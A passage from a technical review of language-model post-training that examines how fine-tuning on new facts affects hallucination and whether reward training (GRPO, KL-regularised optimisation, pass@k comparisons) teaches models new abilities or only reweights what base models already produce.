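A teacher might supply a missing fact by fine-tuning the model on it. To study the effects, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues first had to find out which facts a model lacked (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024). They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They divided the rest into highly known, maybe known and weakly known, according to how reliably the model got them right.

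They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did little harm because the model had learned few of them. With longer training, the model learned them but also hallucinated more, giving wrong answers about facts it previously had right.

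The clearest case was a dataset made up entirely of unknown facts. Accuracy on the full test was 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts that the original model had known best, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Over all the mixtures, a straight-line formula fitted the test accuracy well:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known share learned) − 8.3 × (unknown share learned),

where each share is the number of examples of that kind the model has learned, divided by the size of the dataset. The best training set was neither the most familiar facts nor the unknown ones. It consisted of facts that the model sometimes got right, which suggests again that fine-tuning can improve access to what is already there.

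Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" removed most of the damage from long training. When half the questions in the dataset were unknown, the model trained on the relabelled data was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, however long it trained. But after long training it answered only 55.6% of all questions, so it got about 34% of them right, compared with 38.8% for the model trained without relabelling. Relabelling made the model more reliable when it answered, but didn't teach it the missing facts.

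The 2024 experiment used a single model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced its main finding in two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers mixed 8,000 known facts with 8,000 unknown ones. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on other well-known facts reached 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when they left out the unknown facts.

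The two studies differ on the cause. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) thought the model had probably learned a habit of giving answers it had no basis for, in which case any unknown fact should encourage the habit. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented facts. Facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", damaged the model's recall of real places, but even a million facts about places with random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb42", did almost no damage. This counts against the habit explanation and suggests that new facts interfere with old ones whose representations overlap with theirs. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a result by Sun and colleagues that also fits interference. After a model learns new facts, it becomes more likely to give their answers even in unrelated contexts.

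The damage is also largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model, much like the penalty in RLHF. The drop in performance on well-known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty. Demonstrations can therefore add knowledge, but the training method strongly affects what else changes.

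### Working out what a model needs

If a model has the knowledge but fails because the wording is unfamiliar, a teacher can restate the question or reward the model for handling such wording correctly. Rewards can also help when a stored fact is hard to retrieve, as long as the model sometimes produces the right answer during training. A fact the model lacks has to come from outside, in a demonstration, a correction, a document or an observation. If the question is also in an unfamiliar form, the model may need help with both the form and the missing fact.

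Marking an answer right or wrong can supply a missing fact if there are very few possible answers. If only two candidates stood in last week's election and the model names one as the winner, it can infer from the word "wrong" that the other won. Marking a guess at a random seven-digit number gives the model almost no information, for reasons explained in the next section.

The teacher first has to know which problem the model has, and a wrong answer alone doesn't show that. "BMW" could be the answer of a model that has never come across the Volvo B58, or of one that stores the right answer and cannot bring it out. The model's confidence is not a safe guide either, since it gave its wrong answer a probability of 76%. A few follow-up tests can narrow down the cause:

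| Test | What it suggests if the model now succeeds |
|---|---|
| Ask again in plain, correctly spelt language | The model had trouble with the form of the question |
| Sample many answers | The right answer was within reach but unlikely |
| Offer the right answer among plausible wrong ones, or use a probe | The model stores something about the fact but does not retrieve it |
| Train with rewards on unrelated facts, then ask again | The fact was probably stored, because the training did not supply it |
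| Put the fact in the prompt | The model can use the fact once it has it |

Failure in the first four tests is less informative than success, because another wording, a larger sample or a better probe might still bring out the answer. Lucky guesses can also look like knowledge, especially when there are few possible answers. One way to allow for this is to run the same tests on similar questions about events after the cutoff, where any success must come from guessing or inference. Success in the prompt test doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact or failed to retrieve it, because supplying the fact helps in both cases.

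## What does a reward do to a model's probabilities?

When Yang and colleagues rewarded models for correct factual answers, most of the improvement came on questions the models already answered correctly in some of their samples. The mathematics of reward training predicts this. It also lets us state exactly the claim that rewards only reweight a model, which makes it easier to see what the claim depends on.

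### The optimum under a penalty

Take a single prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer *y*. Each answer has a reward r(y). Training looks for a new distribution *q* that earns a high average reward while staying close to *p*. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)],

where the sum runs over all answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as *q* puts more weight on answers that were unlikely under *p*. The goal is to maximise

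(average reward under q) − β × KL(q‖p),

where β is the price of moving away from the base model. This problem has an exact solution:

q*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. Since r(y) equals β × log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm of the penalty, and the quantity to maximise becomes

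β log Z − β × KL(q‖q*).

The first term does not depend on *q*. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals q*, so no other distribution does as well. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with calculus and describes it as "exponentially tilting" the base model by the reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula to work on control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered on their own.

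Because the formula multiplies each base probability by a factor, an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose β is 0.1 and only one answer earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. The factor for the rewarded answer is exp(10), or about 22,026. After dividing by Z, the results are:

| Probability under the base model | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
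| 1 in a million | 2.2% |
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 45 million |

The benefit fades because of the penalty. Moving all of the probability onto an answer that starts with probability p incurs a penalty of β × log(1/p). For an answer that starts at one in 10,000, the penalty is about 0.92, slightly less than the reward of 1. For one that starts at one in a trillion, it is about 2.8, far more than the reward.

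Lowering the penalty β to about 0.036 would raise the one-in-a-trillion answer to 50%. With no penalty, the optimum puts all of the probability on the rewarded answer, however rare it was. Developers could also keep β at 0.1 and repeat the training, using the trained model as the new base model each time. Each round would apply the factor of 22,026 again, and after three rounds the same answer would reach about 91%.

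So the formula completely rules out only answers that the model had no chance of writing before training, and a language model gives every text it could write a probability above zero. For those texts, the formula gives the endpoint that training should reach, but it assumes that training can find the rewarded answer.

### One step of training

In practice, training moves towards the optimum in small steps, using a limited number of samples. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In the notation of Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, each answer gets an "advantage",

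A_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ,

where R_i is its reward, R̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose one of eight answers is right and earns 1, and the other seven earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer's advantage is about 2.6, and each wrong answer's is about −0.4. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model.

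Adding a KL penalty doesn't help when every answer fails, because its effect on the update depends only on how the current model differs from the base model. At the start of training the two models are the same, so the penalty has no effect. Later it pulls the model back towards the base model, but provides no information about which answer is right.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, a group of *G* answers contains both successes and failures with probability

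1 − s^G − (1 − s)^G.

With groups of eight attempts, the chance that a group includes both a success and a failure, which the model needs in order to learn from it, is 99% when the model succeeds half the time and 0.8% when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, the model would learn from only about one group in 125 million.

Sampling can also make training favour one correct answer over another. At the optimum, two answers with the same reward keep the same ratio to each other as in the base model, but GRPO can only reward the correct answers it happens to sample. Suppose a model gives a common correct answer 70% of the time, a rare correct answer 1% of the time and a wrong answer 29% of the time. In the simplified model that Plyusov and colleagues analyse, an answer missing from the group of sampled answers counts as having earned nothing. If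 the group contains only the common correct answer and the wrong one, the update makes the common answer more likely and the rare correct one less likely.

In this example, a group of two has about a 41% chance of producing an update without containing the rare answer. The chance rises to 87% for a group of eight, then falls to 8% for a group of 256, because small groups often produce no update and large ones usually include the rare answer. Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but with medium-sized groups it became concentrated on a small part of the correct answers. Reward training can therefore shrink a model's effective support while making the model more accurate. To counter this, the researchers gave less weight to groups in which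 most answers were right. With groups of eight, this raised the average pass@256 of a Qwen model on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%.

### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, worked out how many rewards a model needs in order to learn. In their simplified setting, an answer has *L* tokens, each chosen from *v* possibilities. Each prompt has exactly one correct answer, and the model earns a reward only if its whole answer matches. Let α be the base model's probability of giving the correct answer, and ε the error rate that the developers will accept. A third quantity, γ, measures how clearly the network's features separate the right next token from the wrong ones. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of rewards needed grows as

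(1/α + 1/ε) / γ².

The first term is the average number of attempts needed to find the correct answer. It is 1,000 if the base model gives that answer once in a thousand attempts, and a billion if the model gives it once in a billion. One version of their algorithm keeps sampling until an attempt succeeds, then trains on that attempt. This update is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the correct answer, so the reward only identifies which answer to train on.

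If the base model does no better than picking tokens at random, α is 1/v^L, and the amount of search needed grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that, in the worst case, no other method can avoid this "base-model barrier" if it uses the same base model and gets rewards only for whole answers.

The barrier also limits average accuracy. Suppose a model has a reasonable chance of a correct answer on 95% of prompts and can only guess at the other 5%. Rewards can bring its error rate down towards 5% with a moderate number of attempts, but going much lower may take exponentially many.

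Process rewards, which mark each step, remove the exponential cost. If the model learns after every token whether its answer is correct so far, the number of rewards needed grows at worst as

(L × v + 1/ε) / γ².

Guessing a secret seven-digit number shows how much more feedback on each digit can help than feedback on the whole number. There are ten million possibilities if leading zeros are allowed. Someone who hears only whether the whole number is right needs about five million guesses on average. Someone who hears whether each digit is right needs at most ten tries per digit, or 70 in all. The number contains about 23 bits of information. On the first guess, learning whether the whole number is right provides about 2.5 millionths of a bit on average, while learning whether a single digit is right provides almost half a bit.

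Prior knowledge can make up for crude feedback. A guesser who already knew the first four digits would need only about 500 guesses on average, even if told only whether the whole number was right. Similarly, a base model that already gets most of an answer right has much less left to find through the reward.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested their theory on an artificial task with answers of 128 tokens and 32 choices for each token, which allows more than 10^192 possible answers. For four of the 32 types of prompt, the base model's chance of giving the correct answer was below one in a trillion. After 4,000 steps of training with outcome rewards, the chance was still close to zero for all four. With process rewards, the average chance across the four rose.

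These process rewards were perfectly accurate, which may be hard to achieve. Checking whether every token so far matches the only correct answer requires already having that answer. These rewards therefore give much more help than a unit test, which can check a finished program without containing a solution.

### Coverage

The extent to which a base model already gives probability to good answers is called its coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define it using the optimum under a KL penalty. Their coverage coefficient is the largest value, over all prompts and answers, of

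q*(y) / p(y).

In the worked example, the answer whose probability rises from one in 10,000 to 69% has a ratio of about 6,900. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers someone would have to draw from the base model to get a good one.

Foster and colleagues distinguish the number of answers someone has to mark from the number the model has to generate. The first number can be small even when coverage is poor. If the quality of an answer depends in a simple way on a limited number of features, marks on a few well-chosen answers can show how much each feature matters, even when none of those answers is very good.

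An algorithm that knows what makes an answer good must still find one, and in this framework it can only do so by sampling from a model. Foster and colleagues prove that, unless someone marks a large share of all possible answers, the number of samples must in the worst case grow with the coverage coefficient. This limit does not apply to answers that a person writes. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses extra computation to reduce marking. It draws many answers from the base model but submits for marking only those that differ enough from the ones already marked.

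A model can cover each step well but whole answers poorly, as in the earlier example of an answer that needs ten correct steps. Foster and colleagues show that exploring step by step can make the computation needed depend on the coverage of individual tokens, but this requires an extra assumption about what the model can represent.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a measure that depends on the sampling budget. Let π be a distribution that produces good answers, and suppose the model can draw *N* samples. Their coverage profile is

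Cov_N = probability that π(y) / p(y) ≥ N,

where *y* is an answer drawn from π. It measures how much of the good distribution the model underrates by a factor of *N* or more, so a low value is better. For example, suppose π gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, while the model gives A 30% of the time and B 0.01% of the time. The ratios are 3 for A and 1,000 for B. With a budget of 100 samples, the coverage profile is 10%, because B is too rare for the model to find reliably.

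Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, a method that draws *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-N doesn't change the model, so this result does not carry over directly to reward training. For methods like GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary".

Their work also shows why developers may find it hard to predict whether rewards will help. Progress in early training is usually measured by the model's average error in predicting text. In one experiment with a graph puzzle, this error kept falling while the model's coverage sometimes got worse. The average error can fall even as the model becomes less likely to produce the rare answers that a reward would need to reinforce.

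### The same training from different starting points

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the role of the starting probability directly. They trained models to produce a famous film quotation about life and a box of chocolates, with a reward only when the full quotation appeared. Before this training, they fine-tuned one copy of each model to make the quotation more likely and another to suppress it. They estimated each probability from 10,000 samples:

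| Model | Starting point | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | Made more likely | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Suppressed | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | Unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Made more likely | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unmodified | 0% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues write that the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B "failed entirely", but their results show it rising from 0.48% to 10.0%. Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for the first 40 steps and then learned the quotation almost perfectly. The three versions of Qwen2-1.5B make the cleanest comparison, because the larger models differ in more than their starting probabilities.

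These results fit the theory well, but they don't show a fixed limit on what rewards can teach. The unmodified Qwen2-1.5B produced the quotation in 0.31% of attempts, or about once in 320, which is well within its effective support for most sampling budgets. With groups of eight, about 2.5% of groups would have contained a success at the start of training. Longer training or larger groups might have been enough to teach the model the quotation.

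Clay and colleagues then tried more informative rewards. When they scored Qwen3-1.7B by how closely its text matched the quotation, its success rate rose to nearly 50%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factorises into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, and one pair makes both zero, so the answer is 117. A solution like this has distinct steps, and a second language model gave partial credit for reaching any of five parts of a known solution.

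Before training, the model solved the problem in 3.92% of attempts. Training with a reward for the final answer alone raised this to 10.2%, and training with partial credit raised it to 92.2%. Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach behaviour the base model has almost no chance of producing, but this model already solved the problem about once in 26 tries. The version that began with no successes in 128 attempts still had none after training with partial credit, although its average partial score rose to about 0.6. The experiment shows that step-by-step rewards can make learning far more efficient, but not that they can teach a model to reach a correct final answer it previously had almost no chance of producing.

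### What the theory leaves out

Real training can end up somewhere other than the optimum given by the formula. If rewards are random, every answer has the same average reward, so the optimum is the base model. But when Clay and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86% to about 32% within 400 steps.

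The proofs also simplify the network. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu freeze its features, the internal quantities from which it computes the next token, and train only the final linear layer. They assume that these features are already good enough to pick out the right token at every step. The model therefore cannot form new representations and does not need any, so the barrier proof does not show whether rewards create them when training updates the whole network. Foster and colleagues, whose theory has a similar restriction, mention some evidence that fine-tuning leaves the features of large models mostly unchanged. They present their analysis as a starting point for studying the general case.

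The formula also assumes that training can change the probabilities for one prompt without affecting any other. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so success on one can make success on another more likely. Suppose one prompt requires an unusual step that the model takes with a probability of one in 10,000. A second prompt requires the same step three times, so the model solves it about once in a trillion attempts. If β is 0.1 and the model trains on the second prompt alone, its chance of success rises to only about one in 45 million, even at the optimum. But training on the first prompt could raise the probability of the step to 69%. If the step became equally likely each time the second prompt required it, the model would solve that prompt about a third of the time, even if it had never received a reward on it.

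The base-model barrier does not rule out this kind of transfer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's model also shares its trainable weights across prompts, but their barrier is a worst-case result. They prove that some problems exist where no method can avoid the barrier, but they do not show how common such problems are. The experiments with the film quotation and the competition problem could not have detected this transfer, because each gave the model only one target to learn.

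## Do models trained by reward solve problems their base models cannot?

When a model trains on thousands of problems instead of one, it may learn something from an easy problem that helps with a hard one. Researchers look for this effect by giving the base model and the trained model the same problems, with many attempts at each. If the rewards extended what the model can do, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model misses no matter how often it tries.

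Yue and colleagues compared models trained by reward with their base models in 2025 and found that the base models usually solved more problems when given enough attempts. Other teams have since reported the same pattern in new settings, and some have reported the opposite.

### The crossing curves

Most of the trained models in the comparison came from other teams, which had released them publicly. The researchers tested each one against the model it started from:

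| Task | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AMC23, AIME24 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with pictures | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Both models in a pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples. The temperature was 0.6 and top-p was 0.95, and in most tests an answer could be up to 16,384 tokens long. Each model made 128 attempts per problem on most of the mathematics tests, and 1,024 on AMC23 and AIME24, two small sets of competition questions.

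With one attempt per problem, the trained models were clearly better. Two of the strongest, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, scored nearly 30 points higher than their base models on AIME24. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Results on the programming and picture tests followed a similar pattern.

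Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
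| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

As training continued, accuracy on the first attempt rose, but the number of problems the model could solve given more attempts fell, even among those it trained on. On new problems, the final drop was 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. This fits Plyusov and colleagues' account, in which rare correct answers become less likely during training.

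If training by reward only reweights what a model can already do, the problems the trained model solves should be a subset of those its base model solves. On AIME24, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 questions and the trained version solved 19, all among the 23. On a subset of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. But these problem sets are small, and a model may solve a hard problem in one run and miss it in the next by chance. If each of the four AIME24 questions on which the results differed had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all four would have been losses one time in 16.

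### How far the 2025 result reaches

Yue and colleagues' claim that base models overtake their trained versions has exceptions in their own paper. They compared six reward-training algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B, and at 256 attempts all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The model trained with Reinforce++ was slightly ahead on all three sets of problems. Many of the gaps at 256 attempts were only one to three points in either direction, so in those cases it is more accurate to say that the trained models solve about the same range of problems as the base model than a narrower one.

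The researchers made a stronger claim as well, that the base model already contains all the reasoning paths of the trained one. Their main evidence was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token).

For each of two AIME24 problems, researchers sampled 16 answers from each model and measured the trained model's answers by their perplexity under the base model, which is lower when the base model gives the tokens higher probability on average. The trained model's answers scored about as low as the lowest-scoring answers from the base model itself. But two problems are a very small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a rare step. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, replacing one near-certain token with one that has a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. If that token began the decisive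 idea, the base model would almost never find the solution, despite the small change in perplexity.

The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, and the researchers' own training runs were short by later standards. They left open whether a model given much more reward training could overtake its base model. They also suggested that better exploration, or tasks in which a model acts and sees the results over several turns, might produce new reasoning.

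### The same narrowing in other settings

The training data of Qwen and Llama is not public, so outsiders cannot check what it contains. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own base models, with 150 million and one billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text and question-and-answer data. Reward training made one of the distinct kinds of answer in the mixture more common, while the others became much rarer.

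Training with rewards on GSM8K's school math problems also improved scores on the harder MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on AIME. So a model can improve on problems it never trained on even as its answers become less varied. The higher scores don't show that training extended what the model can do, because the base model may solve the same problems given more attempts.

Wu and colleagues counted a question as a gain if only the trained model produced a verified answer within the sampling budget, and as a loss if only the base model did. For each model, total losses outnumbered total gains. They also found that some trained models became less predictable from token to token while their final answers became more uniform. Varied wording is therefore weak evidence that a model is still exploring different solutions.

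Tasks that require tools seemed more likely to show new abilities, since ordinary text contains few examples of a model calling functions and responding to the results. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models of 3 to 35 billion parameters with the finished versions their developers released. The three benchmarks tested calling software functions, buying goods from a simulated shop (WebShop) and using various other tools. Each model had up to 128 attempts at each task.

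The base models needed some help with the format. The researchers gave them a light "harness", which consisted of a simple system prompt and a more forgiving reader for their tool calls. Across eight base models, this raised average success within 32 attempts on the function-calling benchmark from 15% to 49%. With the harness, many base models eventually overtook their finished versions. The results for Gemma 4 31B on WebShop show what had changed:

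| | Solved on every attempt | Solved on some attempts | Never solved in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| Finished model | 26.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |

The finished model was far more reliable on about a quarter of the tasks, but it never solved 44% of them. Larger base models overtook their finished versions in fewer attempts. On WebShop, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma base model needed about three attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter one had not overtaken its finished version after 128. A larger base model probably contains more ways of solving a task, so further training can remove more of them.

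To summarise such curves, Oh and colleagues add up how much a model still stands to gain from extra attempts:

A(K) = Σ (pass@K − pass@k), for k from 1 to K − 1.

The "sharpening tax" is the base model's value minus the finished model's. In a version that adjusts for first-attempt accuracy, the tax at 128 attempts was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The base model did not necessarily solve more tasks in all 36, because this tax can be positive even when the base model solves fewer. For example, a finished model that solves 90% of tasks on the first attempt and 95% eventually has little left to gain, so a base model that climbs slowly from 10% to 90% would produce a positive tax.

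The comparison also covers all training after the initial stage, which may include supervised fine-tuning as well as reward training, and the finished models ran with their longer "thinking" mode switched off. However, the researchers found that reward training on a single task also produced the tax. They reduced it by sampling at a higher temperature on hard prompts and a lower one on easy prompts during training. In two environments, this improved both first-attempt accuracy and the number of tasks solved with many attempts, so at least part of the tax comes from how developers run the training.

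### Evidence that rewards extend a model

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia made the best-known case for extension in *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They started with a model of 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned from DeepSeek's R1, and trained it for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They periodically replaced the reference copy for the KL penalty with a recent version of the model, so that the model could keep moving away from the original. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model failed at every attempt.

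*ProRL* shares four of its eight authors with *The Invisible Leash*, the study by Wu and colleagues in which models lost more solutions than they gained. The two findings are compatible, since a model can gain some solutions even if it loses more.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) asked whether the narrowing depends on the training that comes before the rewards. They trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved copies during training. Starting from each copy, they tried reward training alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, and fine-tuning followed by reward training. The fine-tuning used one worked solution per problem, while the rewards depended only on the final answer and its format.

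Training with rewards alone raised first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% in a copy of the model that had seen only four billion tokens. Its success within 8 and 32 attempts also rose substantially. When fine-tuning came first, it greatly increased success within 32 attempts. The reward training that followed also raised first-attempt accuracy, but slightly reduced success within 32 attempts. The researchers conclude that the earlier fine-tuning causes this sharpening, because the model has already seen solutions to the questions it is later rewarded on.

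In their results, from about ten billion tokens onwards, the model trained only with rewards solved about as many problems within 8 and 32 attempts as the model fine-tuned before reward training. The reward-only model had started out much weaker. This suggests a simpler reading, that reward training looks like extension when it starts from a weak model and like sharpening when fine-tuning has already supplied most of the gain.

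Testing with at most 32 attempts also cannot show whether training extended what a model can do or heavily reweighted what it already had. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, it has about a 27% chance of solving it within 32. Raising the 1% to 10% lifts that chance to about 97%, even though the model could already solve the problem fairly often. The base copies had eight worked examples in their prompts and the trained models had none, so part of the change may come from learning the expected format. Some runs from the earliest copies did not improve, and the reported scores leave those runs out.

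On the harder MATH problems, training with rewards alone worked less well than fine-tuning. Adding ten billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining made reward training much more effective, but enlarging the model to four billion parameters did not increase the gain. Bansal and colleagues found that versions of the model that solved more problems before reward training also solved more after it, which is consistent with the theory of coverage.

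### A curriculum with a little help from a teacher

Reward training gets no useful signal from a problem when every attempt in a group fails. To deal with this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first looked for problems just out of a model's reach by having it attempt each of nearly 2,000 training problems 256 times and sorting them by how many attempts the first success took. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 to 43 of the problems it had solved rarely or not at all. They then applied GRPO to problems in a suitable range of difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times.

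Across five models and three mathematics tests, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by an average of 0.5 points. The effect of ordinary training varied widely across models and tests. It raised the score in seven of the 15 comparisons, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in two. Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, while Llama fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500.

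Cai and colleagues also followed individual problems. Of 538 cases in which a base model failed all 256 attempts, the trained version solved 226. Some of these would have been luck. A model that solves a problem on average once in 256 attempts has a 37% chance of failing all 256 and a 63% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256. But luck alone should move about as many problems from solved to unsolved as from unsolved to solved, and the counts imply that only 38 went from solved to unsolved. However, the counts don't fully match the paper's scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the paper counts 86.

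The low starting scores are another reason for caution. Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7% of MATH500 on the first attempt here, about half the 34.5% that Yue and colleagues measured for the same model. A version of Qwen3-8B already trained on DeepSeek-R1's output solved none of the AIME 2024 questions on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. These scores suggest that the test settings kept the models from solving problems they could already solve, perhaps by cutting long answers short. If so, some of the gain may come from adapting to the settings.

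The teacher's solutions also carry much more information than a reward. The comparison does not include a model that learned from those solutions without the later reward training, so it cannot separate the effect of the solutions from the effect of the rewards. It is good evidence that a few demonstrations can make reward training more productive, but it provides little evidence about rewards on their own.

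### Lucky answers and flawed reasoning

Lucky guesses could account for some of the base models' successes at high numbers of attempts. Answers to AIME questions are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues removed AIME24 questions that seemed easy to guess, leaving 18 of the 30, and the base model still overtook the trained model as the number of attempts grew. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the remaining questions that each model solved least often. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six questions they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six.

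It can be hard to judge whether a solution's reasoning is sound. One of the two solutions printed as examples of correct reasoning is for a problem about a town of 900 residents, which asks how many own all four of the listed items. The Qwen2.5-7B base model chooses the right formula but adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then calculates a second sum as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model still reaches the correct answer, 73. A strict marker would reject this solution, but a lenient one might accept it because the method is right.

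In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Xumeng Wen and colleagues introduced a stricter score, CoT-pass@k, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a correct answer and correct reasoning ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning before an answer). They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its reward-trained version, on five mathematics tests. They read many cases by hand and found that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. Requiring correct reasoning therefore removes some of the successes that had let the base model catch up with the trained one.

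The judge in this experiment was another language model, with eight billion parameters. It checked each solution several times, and the researchers reported results under three rules for accepting a solution: at least one check approves it, most do, or all do. The strictest rule accepts less bad reasoning but may also reject good solutions. With many attempts, a problem can count as solved only because the judge made a mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of flawed solutions, it has a 92% chance of accepting at least one of 50 flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

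Lucky guesses can't explain all of the crossings. The curves crossed for programming too, and a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests. The tool-using tasks also check intermediate actions, which makes accidental success harder.

### Problems beyond 1,024 attempts

Standard tests leave little room for a trained model to improve on its base model. The Qwen2.5-7B base model already solves 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so training could raise that figure by at most 3.8 points. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a benchmark of problems that base models fail to solve.

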